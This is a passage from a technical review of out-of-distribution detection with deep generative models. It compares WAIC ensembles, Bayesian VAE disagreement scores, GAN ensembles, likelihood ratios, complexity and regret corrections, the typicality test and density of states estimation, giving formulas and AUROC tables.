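| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | – | 0.404 / 0.507 | 0.728 / 0.609 | 0.278 / 0.455 |

The Fashion-MNIST row shows why a high WAIC score is not enough to count as a reproduction. The 0.950 that Morningstar and colleagues measured is the highest in the row, but their single VAE already reached 0.931, so the ensemble added little. That VAE was unusual because it encoded each image as only two numbers, and the group reports that the methods it compared with DoSE did much worse when the code was larger. The ensemble also did worse than the single VAE on random noise, falling from 0.998 to 0.878 on uniform noise and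 from 0.997 to 0.852 on Gaussian noise. This is a milder form of the noise failure in the first draft of the WAIC paper.

### Five models carry no guarantee of beating one

Li and colleagues also ask whether a score can be relied on to do at least as well as the likelihood it is meant to repair. They define the gap of a score S as

G(S) = average of S over in-distribution inputs − average of S over outliers

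and the advantage of S as its gap minus the gap of the log-likelihood. A score is "incrementally effective" when its advantage is zero or more. They analysed several existing methods, including WAIC, and found that none has an explicit guarantee of this.

For WAIC the reason follows in one line. If the log-likelihood of one model is about the same as the mean over the ensemble, the means cancel and leave

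advantage of WAIC = average variance over outliers − average variance over in-distribution inputs

In the worked example with invented figures, the variance was 100 for the photograph and 3,600 for the house number, so the advantage is 3,500 nats, enough to turn a gap of −2,240 into one of 1,260. But nothing in the training procedure makes the advantage positive, because each model trains only on in-distribution images and its objective does not involve the other models. Training more models would measure the two variances more precisely without changing which one is larger.

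A positive advantage does not guarantee better detection, because the definition of advantage compares averages and a detector depends on rankings. If every image has a variance of zero except for 1% of the outliers, which have a variance of a million, the advantage is 10,000 nats. But the other 99% of the outliers keep their old places in the ranking, so the AUROC can rise by at most 0.01.

### Why did the same recipe give different results?

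The likelihood of a single Glow trained on CIFAR-10 is almost equally bad at detecting SVHN images as outliers in the original paper and in the repeat. The two differ in how much the likelihoods of the five models vary on SVHN, and several things could have caused this difference.

The most obvious coding mistake would be to compute WAIC in bits per dimension, which nearly eliminates the variance term. This did not happen in the 2020 and 2026 repeats, because WAIC lowered the AUROC on SVHN → CIFAR-10 by about 0.2 in both, so the variance must have been large enough to matter. The two Glow repeats are not fully independent, because they share an architecture and Balaji Lakshminarayanan is an author of both papers. If some detail of that architecture makes separately trained models behave alike, it would have affected both repeats.

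Training length does not seem to explain WAIC's failures. The Glow models of Nalisnick and colleagues were trained on each CIFAR-10 image about 64 times, those of Morningstar and colleagues 250 times, and the flow-matching models up to about 1,400 times. WAIC failed at all three lengths.

Poor model quality is a weak explanation for why WAIC succeeded completely with the original ensemble and later failed. The original models averaged about 3.5 bits per dimension, only about 0.04 worse than the 3.464 of the Glow that Nalisnick's group trained in 2018. The group's 2019 models, on which WAIC failed, followed the same specification. Average quality on photographs may also be irrelevant, since WAIC depends on how the models score images of house numbers.

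Bomatter and colleagues suggest that flow matching gives much more stable likelihoods than Glow did, citing other recent work on its stability. This may partly explain why WAIC failed with their own models, but it cannot explain why it also failed with two ensembles of Glow models. It also does not fully fit their numbers. If the five flow-matching models had agreed almost exactly, the variance would have been negligible and WAIC would have scored about the same as the raw likelihood, but the AUROC changed by more than 0.2 on four of the six pairs. The models disagreed enough to change the ranking, but they disagreed about photographs and house numbers alike.

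The success with VAEs suggests that the type of model matters. The gap between a VAE's lower bound and the true log-likelihood depends on its encoder, which was trained only on the training images. On unfamiliar images, this gap may well differ across the five encoders. Flows don't have this source of disagreement. None of these papers tested the idea, and it doesn't explain the original result, which came from an ensemble of flows.

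One slightly odd training run out of five could have produced the 2018 separation by chance. Suppose that four Glow models give a house number the same log-likelihood and the fifth gives it one δ nats lower. The variance of the five values is then 0.16 δ². Before the variance is subtracted, house numbers score about 2,290 nats higher than photographs. If all five models agree about the photographs, the fifth needs to be off by only about 120 nats, or less than 0.06 bits per dimension, to cancel that difference. A group that trained five more models might therefore not reproduce the separation.

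The published error bars do not address this possibility. Bomatter and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.326 to 0.338 for WAIC on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, but they resampled only the test images and kept the same five models, so the interval does not reflect how much the result would vary with another five. A better test would be to train twenty Glow models with the 2018 recipe and compute WAIC for many different groups of five. If nearly every group separated house numbers from photographs, the recipe would explain the original result. If only the groups containing one particular model did, the original result was probably luck.

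## What other scores compare several trained models?

WAIC includes the mean log-likelihood, which ranks house numbers (SVHN) above photographs (CIFAR-10), so it works only if the variance outweighs this effect. Several groups have dropped the mean and scored an input only by how much the models' outputs for it differ. Others subtract one model's log-likelihood from another's to cancel anything that inflates both.

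### Scoring disagreement alone

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, collected an ensemble from one training run. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the decoder's weights, whereas a Bayesian VAE is meant to approximate the posterior distribution over those weights, which covers every setting that explains the training data well.

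This posterior cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so they drew samples from it with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC). SGHMC uses momentum and noise to keep the weights moving among settings with high posterior probability, where an ordinary optimiser would settle on one. After one pass through the data to let the weights reach such settings, they saved a copy of the weights at every further pass. In one variant all the saved decoders share an encoder, while in the other SGHMC samples the encoder's weights as well.

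Each saved model θ gives an input x a likelihood p(x|θ). The score turns these likelihoods into weights that sum to one, and then combines the weights:

w_θ = p(x|θ) / Σ p(x|θ′)

D(x) = 1 / Σ w_θ²

With M models, D runs from 1 to M, and a low value marks an outlier. Statisticians call the same formula the "effective sample size". By Bayes' rule, adding x to the training data would multiply each model's posterior weight by p(x|θ), so the w values are the models' new shares of the total weight. A familiar image barely changes these shares, while an unfamiliar one shifts nearly all the weight to the few models that happen to fit it. The variance in WAIC comes from the opposite step, removing a point from the training data.

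If five models give an image the same log-likelihood, each has a weight of 0.2, the squared weights sum to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and D is 1/0.2 = 5. If the log-likelihoods are instead −5,000, −5,010, −5,020, −5,030 and −5,040 nats, the second-best model's likelihood is e⁻¹⁰ times that of the best model, or about 0.00005. The best model then has a weight of about 0.99995, and D is about 1.0001.

Ordinary images can also have a D near 1, because ten nats is a small difference when an image's log-likelihood is in the thousands. In the earlier WAIC example, the photograph's five log-likelihoods had a standard deviation of 10 nats. If they follow a Gaussian, the best model leads the runner-up by 6.7 nats on average, and a lead of that size gives a D of 1.0025. The house number's standard deviation was 60 nats, so the average lead is 40 nats, which gives a D that differs from 1 only in the 18th decimal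 place. In exact arithmetic, D still ranks the two images correctly. But standard double precision rounds D to exactly 1 for any lead above about 37 nats, so outliers with larger leads cannot be ranked against each other.

Most of the ensemble also has almost no effect on the score once the differences are large. If two models tie at the top and the other three are 1,000 nats lower, D is 2, so the input looks more normal than one for which a single model leads the other four by 10 nats.

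D is therefore most informative when the models' log-likelihoods differ by about a nat. This might happen with copies saved from one training run, but is unlikely with separately trained Glow models. In Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's histograms for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, clothing images score towards the high end and MNIST digits towards the low end, so the scores did not all collapse to 1.

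### Two tests of the Bayesian VAE

On Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato reported an AUROC of 0.921 for the variant that samples the encoder and 0.904 for the one that shares it. The likelihood of a single VAE reached 0.557, and WAIC with five VAEs reached 0.541. On SVHN → CIFAR-10, the two variants scored 0.814 and 0.807, against 0.574 for the likelihood and 0.293 for WAIC. They did not report results for the more familiar CIFAR-10 → SVHN, where they noted that their VAE's likelihood performed decently.

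In a harder test, the model trained on eight of the ten kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST and had to flag the other two. Averaged over five such splits, the better variant scored 0.693 and the likelihood 0.565. New kinds of clothing are much closer to the training data than digits are, and the models disagreed about them less reliably.

Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, applied the same idea to 200 sampled decoders and tested each pair of datasets in both directions. They compared SGHMC with two other ways of sampling: Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through. They also proposed a simpler score, the standard deviation of the 200 log-likelihoods.

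| Pair | Sampling | Averaged likelihood | WAIC | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | SGHMC | 0.404 | 0.558 | 0.953 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | SWAG | 0.251 | 0.199 | 0.800 | 0.199 |
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | SGHMC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | SWAG | 0.968 | 0.804 | 0.949 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SGHMC | 0.604 | 0.624 | 0.804 | 0.925 |
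| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SWAG | 0.603 | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.713 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | SGHMC | 0.571 | 0.622 | 0.853 | 0.947 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 0.590 | 0.628 | 0.776 | 0.593 |

Bayes by Backprop gave results close to those of SGHMC. With either method, the standard deviation beat D on all four pairs, and WAIC did worse than both scores on every pair except MNIST → Fashion-MNIST, where the likelihood already works. Glazunov and Zarras blame the mean in WAIC, because log-likelihoods differ greatly between images, especially on varied datasets, and this hides the smaller differences between models on a single image.

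With SWAG, the AUROC of the standard deviation fell to 0.199 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, so the models usually disagreed more about clothing than about digits. WAIC had the same AUROC as the standard deviation on both greyscale pairs, so the variance must have completely outweighed the mean. D did better, at 0.800, plausibly because some of the decoders drawn by SWAG were bad. Bad decoders inflate the standard deviation, but D gives them almost no weight.

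Measuring the spread on held-out training images, which requires no outliers, can show whether D has collapsed to 1 and whether the variance is much larger than the mean. This doesn't tell us whether the spread will be larger or smaller on outliers.

### Autoencoders that agree about house numbers

An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them, like a VAE but without the randomness in the code. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, sampled autoencoder weights in several ways, including by training an ensemble of five networks separately. They also varied the distribution that turns reconstruction errors into a likelihood, and found that this choice matters a lot.

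Many VAEs for greyscale images use a Bernoulli distribution, which is meant for pixels that are either black or white. A perfectly reconstructed pixel of brightness x, between 0 and 1, has a log-likelihood of x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), which is 0 for pure black or white and −0.69 for mid-grey. An image with a lot of pure black, such as an MNIST digit, can therefore score higher than a perfectly reconstructed grey shirt. A Gaussian distribution, which penalises the squared error, does not have this bias.

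The results for the ensemble of five show how much hangs on the distribution, and how little it matters for the variance:

| Pair | Bernoulli: mean | Bernoulli: variance | Gaussian: mean | Gaussian: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.230 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.440 | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.960 |
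| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.603 | 0.086 | 0.039 | 0.065 |

A single ordinary autoencoder with a Gaussian likelihood reached 0.978 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST. On that pair, changing the pixel distribution helped as much as using an ensemble. One can also justify this choice in advance, since Fashion-MNIST pixels are not all black or white.

On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the variance of the log-likelihood failed for every model that Yong and colleagues tried, with AUROCs from 0.048 to 0.211. The networks reconstructed house numbers almost perfectly, although they had not been trained on any. Yong and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to copy their input instead of learning what photographs look like. Neither sparsity nor regularisation fixed this.

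The last two rows of the table fit that account. Photographs had larger Gaussian errors and larger variance than house numbers, whichever dataset the autoencoders trained on. The variance seems to measure how hard an image is to reconstruct, so it flags photographs as outliers when the models trained on house numbers but cannot flag house numbers when they trained on photographs.

Glazunov and Zarras nevertheless got 0.925 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN from the standard deviation, which ranks images in the same order as the variance. They used VAEs, sampled only the decoder, and trained for 1,000 passes with a code of 70 numbers. Yong and colleagues trained for 20 passes with a code of 100. Neither group varied these settings one at a time on this pair, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

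### Ensembles of GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. A GAN does not provide a likelihood, but the discriminator's output can serve as a score. Choi and Jang pointed out that a single discriminator learns only the border between real images and its own generator's fakes, and its output is arbitrary elsewhere. A discriminator trained on MNIST had an AUROC of 0.008 on Gaussian noise, so it rated nearly all the noise as more real than digits.

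One method trains several GANs, freezes each generator, fine-tunes the discriminators for another 4,000 steps, and uses the variance of the discriminators' outputs as the outlier score. Each GAN learns a different boundary, and the hope is that the discriminators agree only near the training data. Using the variance raised the MNIST result from 0.008 to 1.00 on Gaussian noise and from 0.815 to 1.00 on Fashion-MNIST images.

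With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the gains were modest. The AUROC rose from 0.572 to 0.744 on CelebA and from 0.491 to 0.626 on ImageNet, but fell from 0.683 to 0.623 on SVHN. The method doesn't use likelihoods, so it avoids Glow's failure on SVHN, but it still doesn't detect SVHN images well.

The figures for discriminators trained on Fashion-MNIST may be wrong. In the revised paper, all eight are identical to the results for the rate of a VAE. The two sets of values differ in the first draft, so one column in the revised paper is probably a copying mistake.

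Han, Chen and Liu (2021), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, train several generators and discriminators and average the outlier score over all generator-discriminator pairs, instead of using variances. Each training step pairs one generator and one discriminator at random. The generators are autoencoders, and for most of the designs tested, the score combines the reconstruction error with the difference between the discriminator's internal representations of an image and its reconstruction. They suggest that about three generators and three discriminators are enough.

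They tested the ensembles on CIFAR-10 by leaving out each of the ten classes in turn and treating it as the outlier. The average AUROC rose for all four GAN designs, for example from 0.611 to 0.685 for f-AnoGAN and from 0.731 to 0.868 for Skip-GANomaly. The change varied widely between classes. For Skip-GANomaly, the AUROC rose from 0.448 to 0.998 for birds but fell from 0.931 to 0.764 for frogs.

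Averaging can help here because GAN training is unstable, so part of each detector's error is random. Averaging did almost nothing for five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, where all five make the same mistake.

### Searching for architectures with a high WAIC

The first draft of the WAIC paper suggested that five models with the same architecture may be too similar. In *NADS*, Ardywibowo, Boluki and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm to choose the architectures, with WAIC as the objective. Architecture search usually looks for the single best network, but theirs looks for a probability distribution over networks from which one can draw an ensemble.

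The search keeps Glow's overall structure but varies the inside of its coupling layers, which shift and rescale half of the channels. Each slot in a coupling layer holds one of several operations, such as a convolution, a pooling step or a direct connection that skips the slot. The algorithm keeps a probability for each option, draws four designs at a time, computes their WAIC on training images, and adjusts the probabilities to raise it. To reduce computation, the designs share weights, and a smooth approximation replaces the either-or choice between operations so that gradient descent can choose among them. The search took less than a day on one graphics card. Ardywibowo and colleagues then drew five designs and trained each from scratch for 150,000 steps.

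| CIFAR-10 as training set, outliers from | Five copies of Glow | Five designs from the search |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.935 | 0.977 |
| Texture (photographs of surfaces) | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.916 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.784 | 0.912 |

The search helped in every row, and most on CIFAR-100, whose images look the most like the training data. The paper's headline gain of 57% comes from a separate comparison on a single pair of datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the training set. In that comparison, the false positive rate was about 0.01%, down from 57.8% for a classifier-based method.

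The middle column shows a plain Glow ensemble working on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, which matters for whether anyone can reproduce the 2018 result. One difference from the failed repeats is that Ardywibowo and colleagues enlarged all images to 64×64 pixels, which gives the variance more weight against the mean. They did not run the same ensemble at 32×32, so it is unclear whether the enlargement explains the better result.

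The search uses no outliers, which is a strength but also limits what the target can achieve. A high WAIC on training images rewards designs that agree about familiar images, but the score also needs them to disagree about unfamiliar ones, which the target does not reward.

### Subtracting a background model

The remaining scores assume that a high likelihood combines two things, one of which any reasonable model would pick up. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) came to this idea in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* while trying to flag DNA sequences from unknown bacteria. They found that the likelihood depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C, a crude property that bacteria from different groups can share. On Fashion-MNIST, the likelihood depended in the same way on the share of black pixels, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood in a PixelCNN++.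 That model does not use the Bernoulli distribution, so the bias that Yong and colleagues found in that distribution cannot be the whole reason that likelihood rises with the share of black pixels.

Ren and colleagues suppose that an input consists of a background part and a semantic part, which carries the patterns specific to the training data, and that the two are independent. The log-likelihood is then a sum of two terms. To remove the background term, they train a second network of the same design, the background model θ₀, on damaged copies of the training data. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

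LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

A low value indicates an outlier. The method damages an image by picking each pixel with probability μ and replacing its value with a different one chosen at random, imitating genetic mutation. If μ is well chosen, this destroys shapes but leaves the general statistics, such as large dark areas, mostly intact.

An example with invented figures shows the cancellation. Suppose the main model gives a shirt −800 nats for its background and −900 for its shape, while the background model gives it −800 and −1,300. The shirt's ratio is −1,700 + 2,100 = 400. If a digit gets −500 and −300 from the main model, and −500 and −310 from the background model, its ratio is 10. The digit's likelihood is 900 nats higher than the shirt's, but its low ratio marks it as an outlier, because the main model predicts its shape barely better than the background model does. The measured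 ratios likewise clustered around zero for digits and were mostly positive for clothing.

Unlike WAIC's ranking, the ratio's ranking of inputs does not depend on the unit. Both terms of the ratio are log-likelihoods, so converting nats to bits per dimension rescales the whole score.

With PixelCNN++, the ratio raised the AUROC on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST from 0.089 to 0.973, and to 0.994 when the background model also had a penalty on large weights. WAIC with five models scored 0.221 on the same pair. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to an average of about 0.93 over ten runs. The standard error was 0.03 to 0.04, so single runs must have varied considerably. On the DNA sequences the gain was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755.

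The ratio did not work as well with the VAEs of Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, where it scored 0.617 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, only slightly above the plain likelihood. They used the originally recommended mutation rate of 0.2, which suits a PixelCNN++ but may not suit a VAE.

The mutation rate is the weak point of the method. At a rate near zero, the background model is a copy of the main model and the ratio is close to zero for everything. At a very high rate, the background model trains only on noise and no longer captures the background. Ren and colleagues found that rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked in most of their experiments, but they picked the exact value by testing on outliers, which were always different from those in the final test. They used images of letters for Fashion-MNIST, a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-10, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the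 DNA model.

Letters on a plain background closely resemble MNIST digits, though, and someone who doesn't know what the outliers will look like could not choose such a helpful stand-in. Ren and colleagues also show that simulated outliers can replace real ones. If the training data has labels, another option is to leave out one class, train on the rest, and choose the rate that works best for detecting the missing class. This tunes the score for outliers that resemble the training data, which are harder to detect and arguably more useful to catch.

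### A file compressor as the second model

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019), Serrà and colleagues proposed using an ordinary image compressor such as PNG as the background model instead of a neural network. They built on the observation that likelihood rises as images get simpler. To show this, they simplified images of random noise by smoothing them in larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood increased.

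The length of a compressed file measures the complexity of an image. It also corresponds to a probability, because a lossless code that spends L bits on an image implicitly assigns it a probability of about 2 to the power −L. Subtracting the two lengths therefore gives another likelihood ratio:

S(x) = −log₂ p_θ(x) − L(x)

The term −log₂ p_θ(x) is the number of bits an ideal code based on the generative model would need, and L(x) is the number the compressor needs. Here a high S marks an outlier. S is low when the model encodes an image in far fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor, which should happen only for images like those in the training set.

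Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow averages 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on SVHN. If the compressor needed 4.30 and 2.90, the photograph would score 3.46 − 4.30 = −0.84 and the house number 2.39 − 2.90 = −0.51. House numbers are simple, so both methods encode them in fewer bits, but Glow saves less relative to the compressor on them than on photographs.

Serrà and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.950 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN and 0.998 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST using Glow and FLIF, a stronger compressor than PNG. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, the AUROCs were 0.929 and 0.967.

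This correction has less to tune than the mutation method, because the compressor needs no training and has no mutation rate. One still has to choose a compressor, but can do so without outliers by running several on each image and keeping the shortest file, since a shorter file is a better estimate of how simple the image is.

A compressor may not be the right background model for every kind of outlier, because it exploits repetition and smooth areas and so corrects for simplicity and little else. The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction were both first shown to work on pairs with simple outliers, so how well they work on other pairs is a separate question.

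### Refitting a VAE to a single image

Xiao, Yan and Amit introduced likelihood regret in 2020, in *Likelihood Regret*, as a score for VAEs. It compares the trained VAE with a version of itself that has adapted to the test image. The decoder stays frozen. Starting from the encoder's output for the image, an optimiser adjusts the distribution over codes until the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood is as high as possible. The regret is the improvement:

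regret(x) = max over q of bound(x; q) − bound(x; q_encoder)

A high value marks an outlier. The encoder learned to produce good codes for training images, so there should be little to gain on similar images and more on unfamiliar ones.

Because the decoder does not change, neither does the true log-likelihood log p(x). The bound falls short of it by the KL divergence between q and the true posterior over codes, so log p(x) cancels in the subtraction and only the divergences remain:

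regret(x) = KL(q_encoder ‖ p(z|x)) − min over q of KL(q ‖ p(z|x))

The regret score measures how far the encoder's guess is from the best guess available to it, and contains no likelihood. Encoder errors may also be why WAIC worked with five VAEs, but regret measures these errors directly and needs only one trained model.

As an invented example, suppose refitting raises a photograph's bound from −7,300 to −7,280 nats and a house number's from −5,200 to −5,050. Before refitting, the house number looks more normal because its bound is 2,100 nats higher, but its regret is 150 nats against the photograph's 20, so the detector flags it. Xiao and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.988 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST and 0.875 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN.

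The idea suits VAEs because the code is a bottleneck, so refitting can reach only images that the frozen decoder can produce. Refitting all the weights of a Glow or a PixelCNN++ to a single image could raise the likelihood of almost any image, so the improvement would be weak evidence of whether the image was familiar.

The user has to choose the number and size of the optimisation steps. Too few steps leave the regret near zero for every image. The user can continue until the bounds on held-out training images stop rising, although outliers may need more steps. The size of the code is harder to choose. The copying autoencoders of Yong and colleagues suggest that a large code lets a network handle house numbers as easily as photographs, and the user cannot detect this from the training data alone.

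## How does density of states estimation combine several statistics of one model?

Density of states estimation (DoSE) uses a single trained model and grew out of the typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019. That test uses only one statistic, flagging inputs whose log-likelihood is unusually high or low compared with the training data. It misses some outliers, so one statistic may not be enough.

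### One statistic: the typicality test

The test takes a batch of M inputs, on the assumption that they all come from the same source, and measures how far their average negative log-likelihood lies from the entropy of the model:

ε̂ = |(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ|

With M = 1 this is the quantity that defines the typical set. A large ε̂ marks the whole batch as outliers.

Ĥ is an estimate because nobody can calculate the entropy of a deep model exactly. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated it by averaging negative log-likelihoods, and got better results almost everywhere when they averaged over the training images than over samples from the model. With a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test flagged no batches of notMNIST letters when it used the sample-based estimate, even with 25 images per batch, but flagged all batches of that size when it used the training-set estimate. In practice, then,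 the test compares new inputs with the training data rather than with the model's samples.

The threshold comes from a bootstrap, which draws 50 batches of M images with replacement from 5,000 held-out in-distribution images, computes ε̂ for each batch, and takes the 99th percentile of the 50 values. About 1% of in-distribution batches should then exceed the threshold, and setting it requires no outliers. The threshold is rough because the 99th percentile of 50 values lies between the two largest, but Nalisnick and colleagues saw no marked change when they drew more batches.

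Batches matter because the log-likelihoods of single images vary so much. Suppose those of CIFAR-10 images follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1,400 nats, an invented but plausible figure. A threshold with 1% false alarms then lies about 3,600 nats from the mean for single images, 2,550 nats for averages of two images and 1,140 nats for averages of ten. SVHN images have log-likelihoods about 2,290 nats higher than CIFAR-10 images, so only batches of ten would reliably cross the threshold.

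With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of size two and all those of size ten, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. An ordinary t-test on the log-likelihoods flagged 44% and 100% of SVHN batches at the same two sizes, so the bootstrap added little on this pair of datasets.

Nalisnick and colleagues also ran a version of the test that uses the Gaussian term of the log-likelihood and ignores the volume term. This version, the annulus method, checks whether the flow maps an image to a point at the right distance from the origin. The table gives the percentage of batches that each version flagged.

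| Glow trained on | Batches from | Full log-likelihood, M = 2 | Gaussian term only, M = 2 | Full log-likelihood, M = 10 | Gaussian term only, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 9 | 100 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 8 | 96 | 69 | 100 |

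The last two rows come from the same trained network. The Gaussian term detected nearly all the letters in batches of two but never detected the digits. The full log-likelihood detected the digits in batches of ten but detected the letters poorly. Someone who did not know which outliers to expect would want both statistics.

### When the averages agree

As the batch grows, ε̂ approaches the gap between the average negative log-likelihoods of the outliers and the training data. If the two averages are equal, increasing the batch size doesn't help detect the outliers. A Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10 had this problem. The log-likelihood histograms of the two datasets peaked at nearly the same value. ε̂ was even smaller for CIFAR-10 images than for held-out CelebA images, so any threshold that flagged the CIFAR-10 images would also have flagged the CelebA ones.

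The test also flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches for a model trained on CIFAR-10, even with 150 images per batch. For a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, it flagged only 1% of notMNIST batches of 25 images. A slower test that compares the images themselves, using gradients from the same PixelCNN, flagged every batch of 10, so information that distinguishes the two datasets was available but missing from the log-likelihood.

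Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the likelihoods of deep generative models have a fundamental limitation. Morningstar and colleagues disagreed about the CelebA case. They thought the problem there came from reducing two useful numbers to their sum.

### An idea from statistical physics

Density of states estimation takes its name from statistical physics, where the density of states is the number of configurations of a system that share a given value of some property, such as energy. In a gas at a fixed temperature, any single high-energy configuration is less probable than any single low-energy one, but there are far more high-energy configurations. The observed energy depends on both the probability of each configuration and the number of configurations at each energy.

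For a model, the negative log-likelihood plays the role of energy. In the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, let u = r²/2 be the part of the energy that depends on the distance r from the origin. The distribution of u over samples is

p(u) ∝ u^(d/2 − 1) × e^(−u)

As u grows, the factor e^(−u) accounts for the falling density at each point, and the power of u accounts for the growing number of points. Their product peaks at r² = d − 2, very close to the typical set. Morningstar and colleagues describe their rule as using the "probability of the model probability" instead of the model probability.

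The name "density of states" is borrowed loosely from physics, where it means the number of configurations available at each energy. Outlier detection instead needs that number multiplied by the probability of each configuration, which a histogram of the training data's energies estimates.

The same reasoning applies to any statistic. Morningstar and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from a 100-dimensional Gaussian and compared the origin with them on four statistics, three of which show that it is an outlier. Its distance from the centre and its negative log-likelihood are both far lower than those of typical samples. Its largest coordinate is 0, while the largest of a sample's 100 coordinates is typically around 2.5 and has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being zero or less. The fourth statistic, the first coordinate, does not show that the origin is an outlier, because 0 is its most likely value.

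### Three statistics for Glow, five for a VAE

For Glow, Morningstar and colleagues use the log-probability of the latent point z that the flow maps the image to (the Gaussian term), the log-determinant of the Jacobian (the volume term), and their sum, which is the log-likelihood. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) uses the same three statistics as a baseline for recordings of brain activity, with an integral in place of the log-determinant because its flow is continuous.

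A VAE offers more choice:

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy between the encoder's distribution and the prior | How unusual the code is under the prior |
| Entropy of the encoder's distribution | How uncertain the encoder is about the code |
| Rate | The first statistic minus the second |
| Distortion | How well the decoder reconstructs the image |
| Importance-weighted estimate of the log-likelihood | The overall likelihood, usually more accurate than the VAE's ordinary lower bound |

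Each of these is an average over possible codes, which the method approximates with 16 random draws. The random seed depends on the image, so the same image always gets the same score.

DoSE scores each statistic only by how common its value is among the training images, so we don't have to specify whether high or low values indicate an outlier. For example, an unusually good reconstruction counts against an image as much as an unusually poor one.

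### From statistics to a score

The procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside 10% of the training data and train the generative model on the rest.
2. Compute the chosen statistics for every training image.
3. Fit a density to these values, either one density per statistic or one boundary around all of them together.
4. Score the training images and the held-out images.
5. Check that the two sets of scores agree, since a mismatch means the model has memorised its training images.
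6. Choose what share of held-out images to reject, and read off the threshold. To reject 1% of 5,000 images, put the threshold just above the 50th lowest score.

The first way to carry out step 3 is a kernel density estimate (KDE), which places a narrow Gaussian bump on each training value and adds up the bumps. For the statistic T_j and n training images, the density at a value t is

f_j(t) = (1/nh) Σᵢ φ((t − T_j(xᵢ)) / h)

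where φ is the standard Gaussian density and h is the width of the bumps. The score of a new input is the sum over the statistics,

DoSE(x) = Σⱼ log f_j(T_j(x))

and a low score marks an outlier. This treats the statistics as independent, because the log-probability of several independent events is the sum of their log-probabilities.

The width h is the standard deviation of the statistic times n^(−1/5), the default in the SciPy library. With 45,000 training images, h is about 0.12 standard deviations. Bumps this narrow make the score fall steeply outside the range of the training data. A value one standard deviation beyond the most extreme training image scores about 36 nats lower than that image, and a value two standard deviations beyond scores about 145 nats lower. By comparison, the log density of a true Gaussian falls by only 4.5 nats between four and five standard deviations from its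 mean.

The second way is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around most of the training points in the space of all the statistics. An input's score is its position relative to that boundary. Because the statistics have very different spreads, Morningstar and colleagues first rotate and rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. For Glow, the log-likelihood is exactly the sum of the other two statistics, so the three values vary in only two directions, and rescaling the third direction would amplify rounding errors.

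The check in step 5 mattered because, without special measures, both the VAEs and the Glow models memorised their training images to an extreme degree. Penalising large weights remedied this for Glow. For the VAEs, the remedy included starting β, the weight on the rate, at 100 and halving it every three passes through the data. With these changes, the mismatch between the two sets of scores was typically about 1%.

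These measures qualify the claim that DoSE works on any already trained model. If a model has memorised its training set, new images of the same kind will have statistics unlike those of the training images, and many will look like outliers. Fitting the densities to held-out images would be a simple safeguard, and Bomatter and colleagues found that this changed little for their flow-matching models.

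### Adding densities or adding their logarithms

In their main text, Morningstar and colleagues sum the log-densities of the statistics, as in the formula above, but in an appendix they write the score as the sum of the densities themselves. The two rules can rank the same two inputs in opposite order.

Suppose two statistics each follow a standard Gaussian on the training data. Input A has values of 1.5 and 1.5, which are slightly unusual. Input B has values of 0 and 6, and a value of 6 would be extremely rare among training images.

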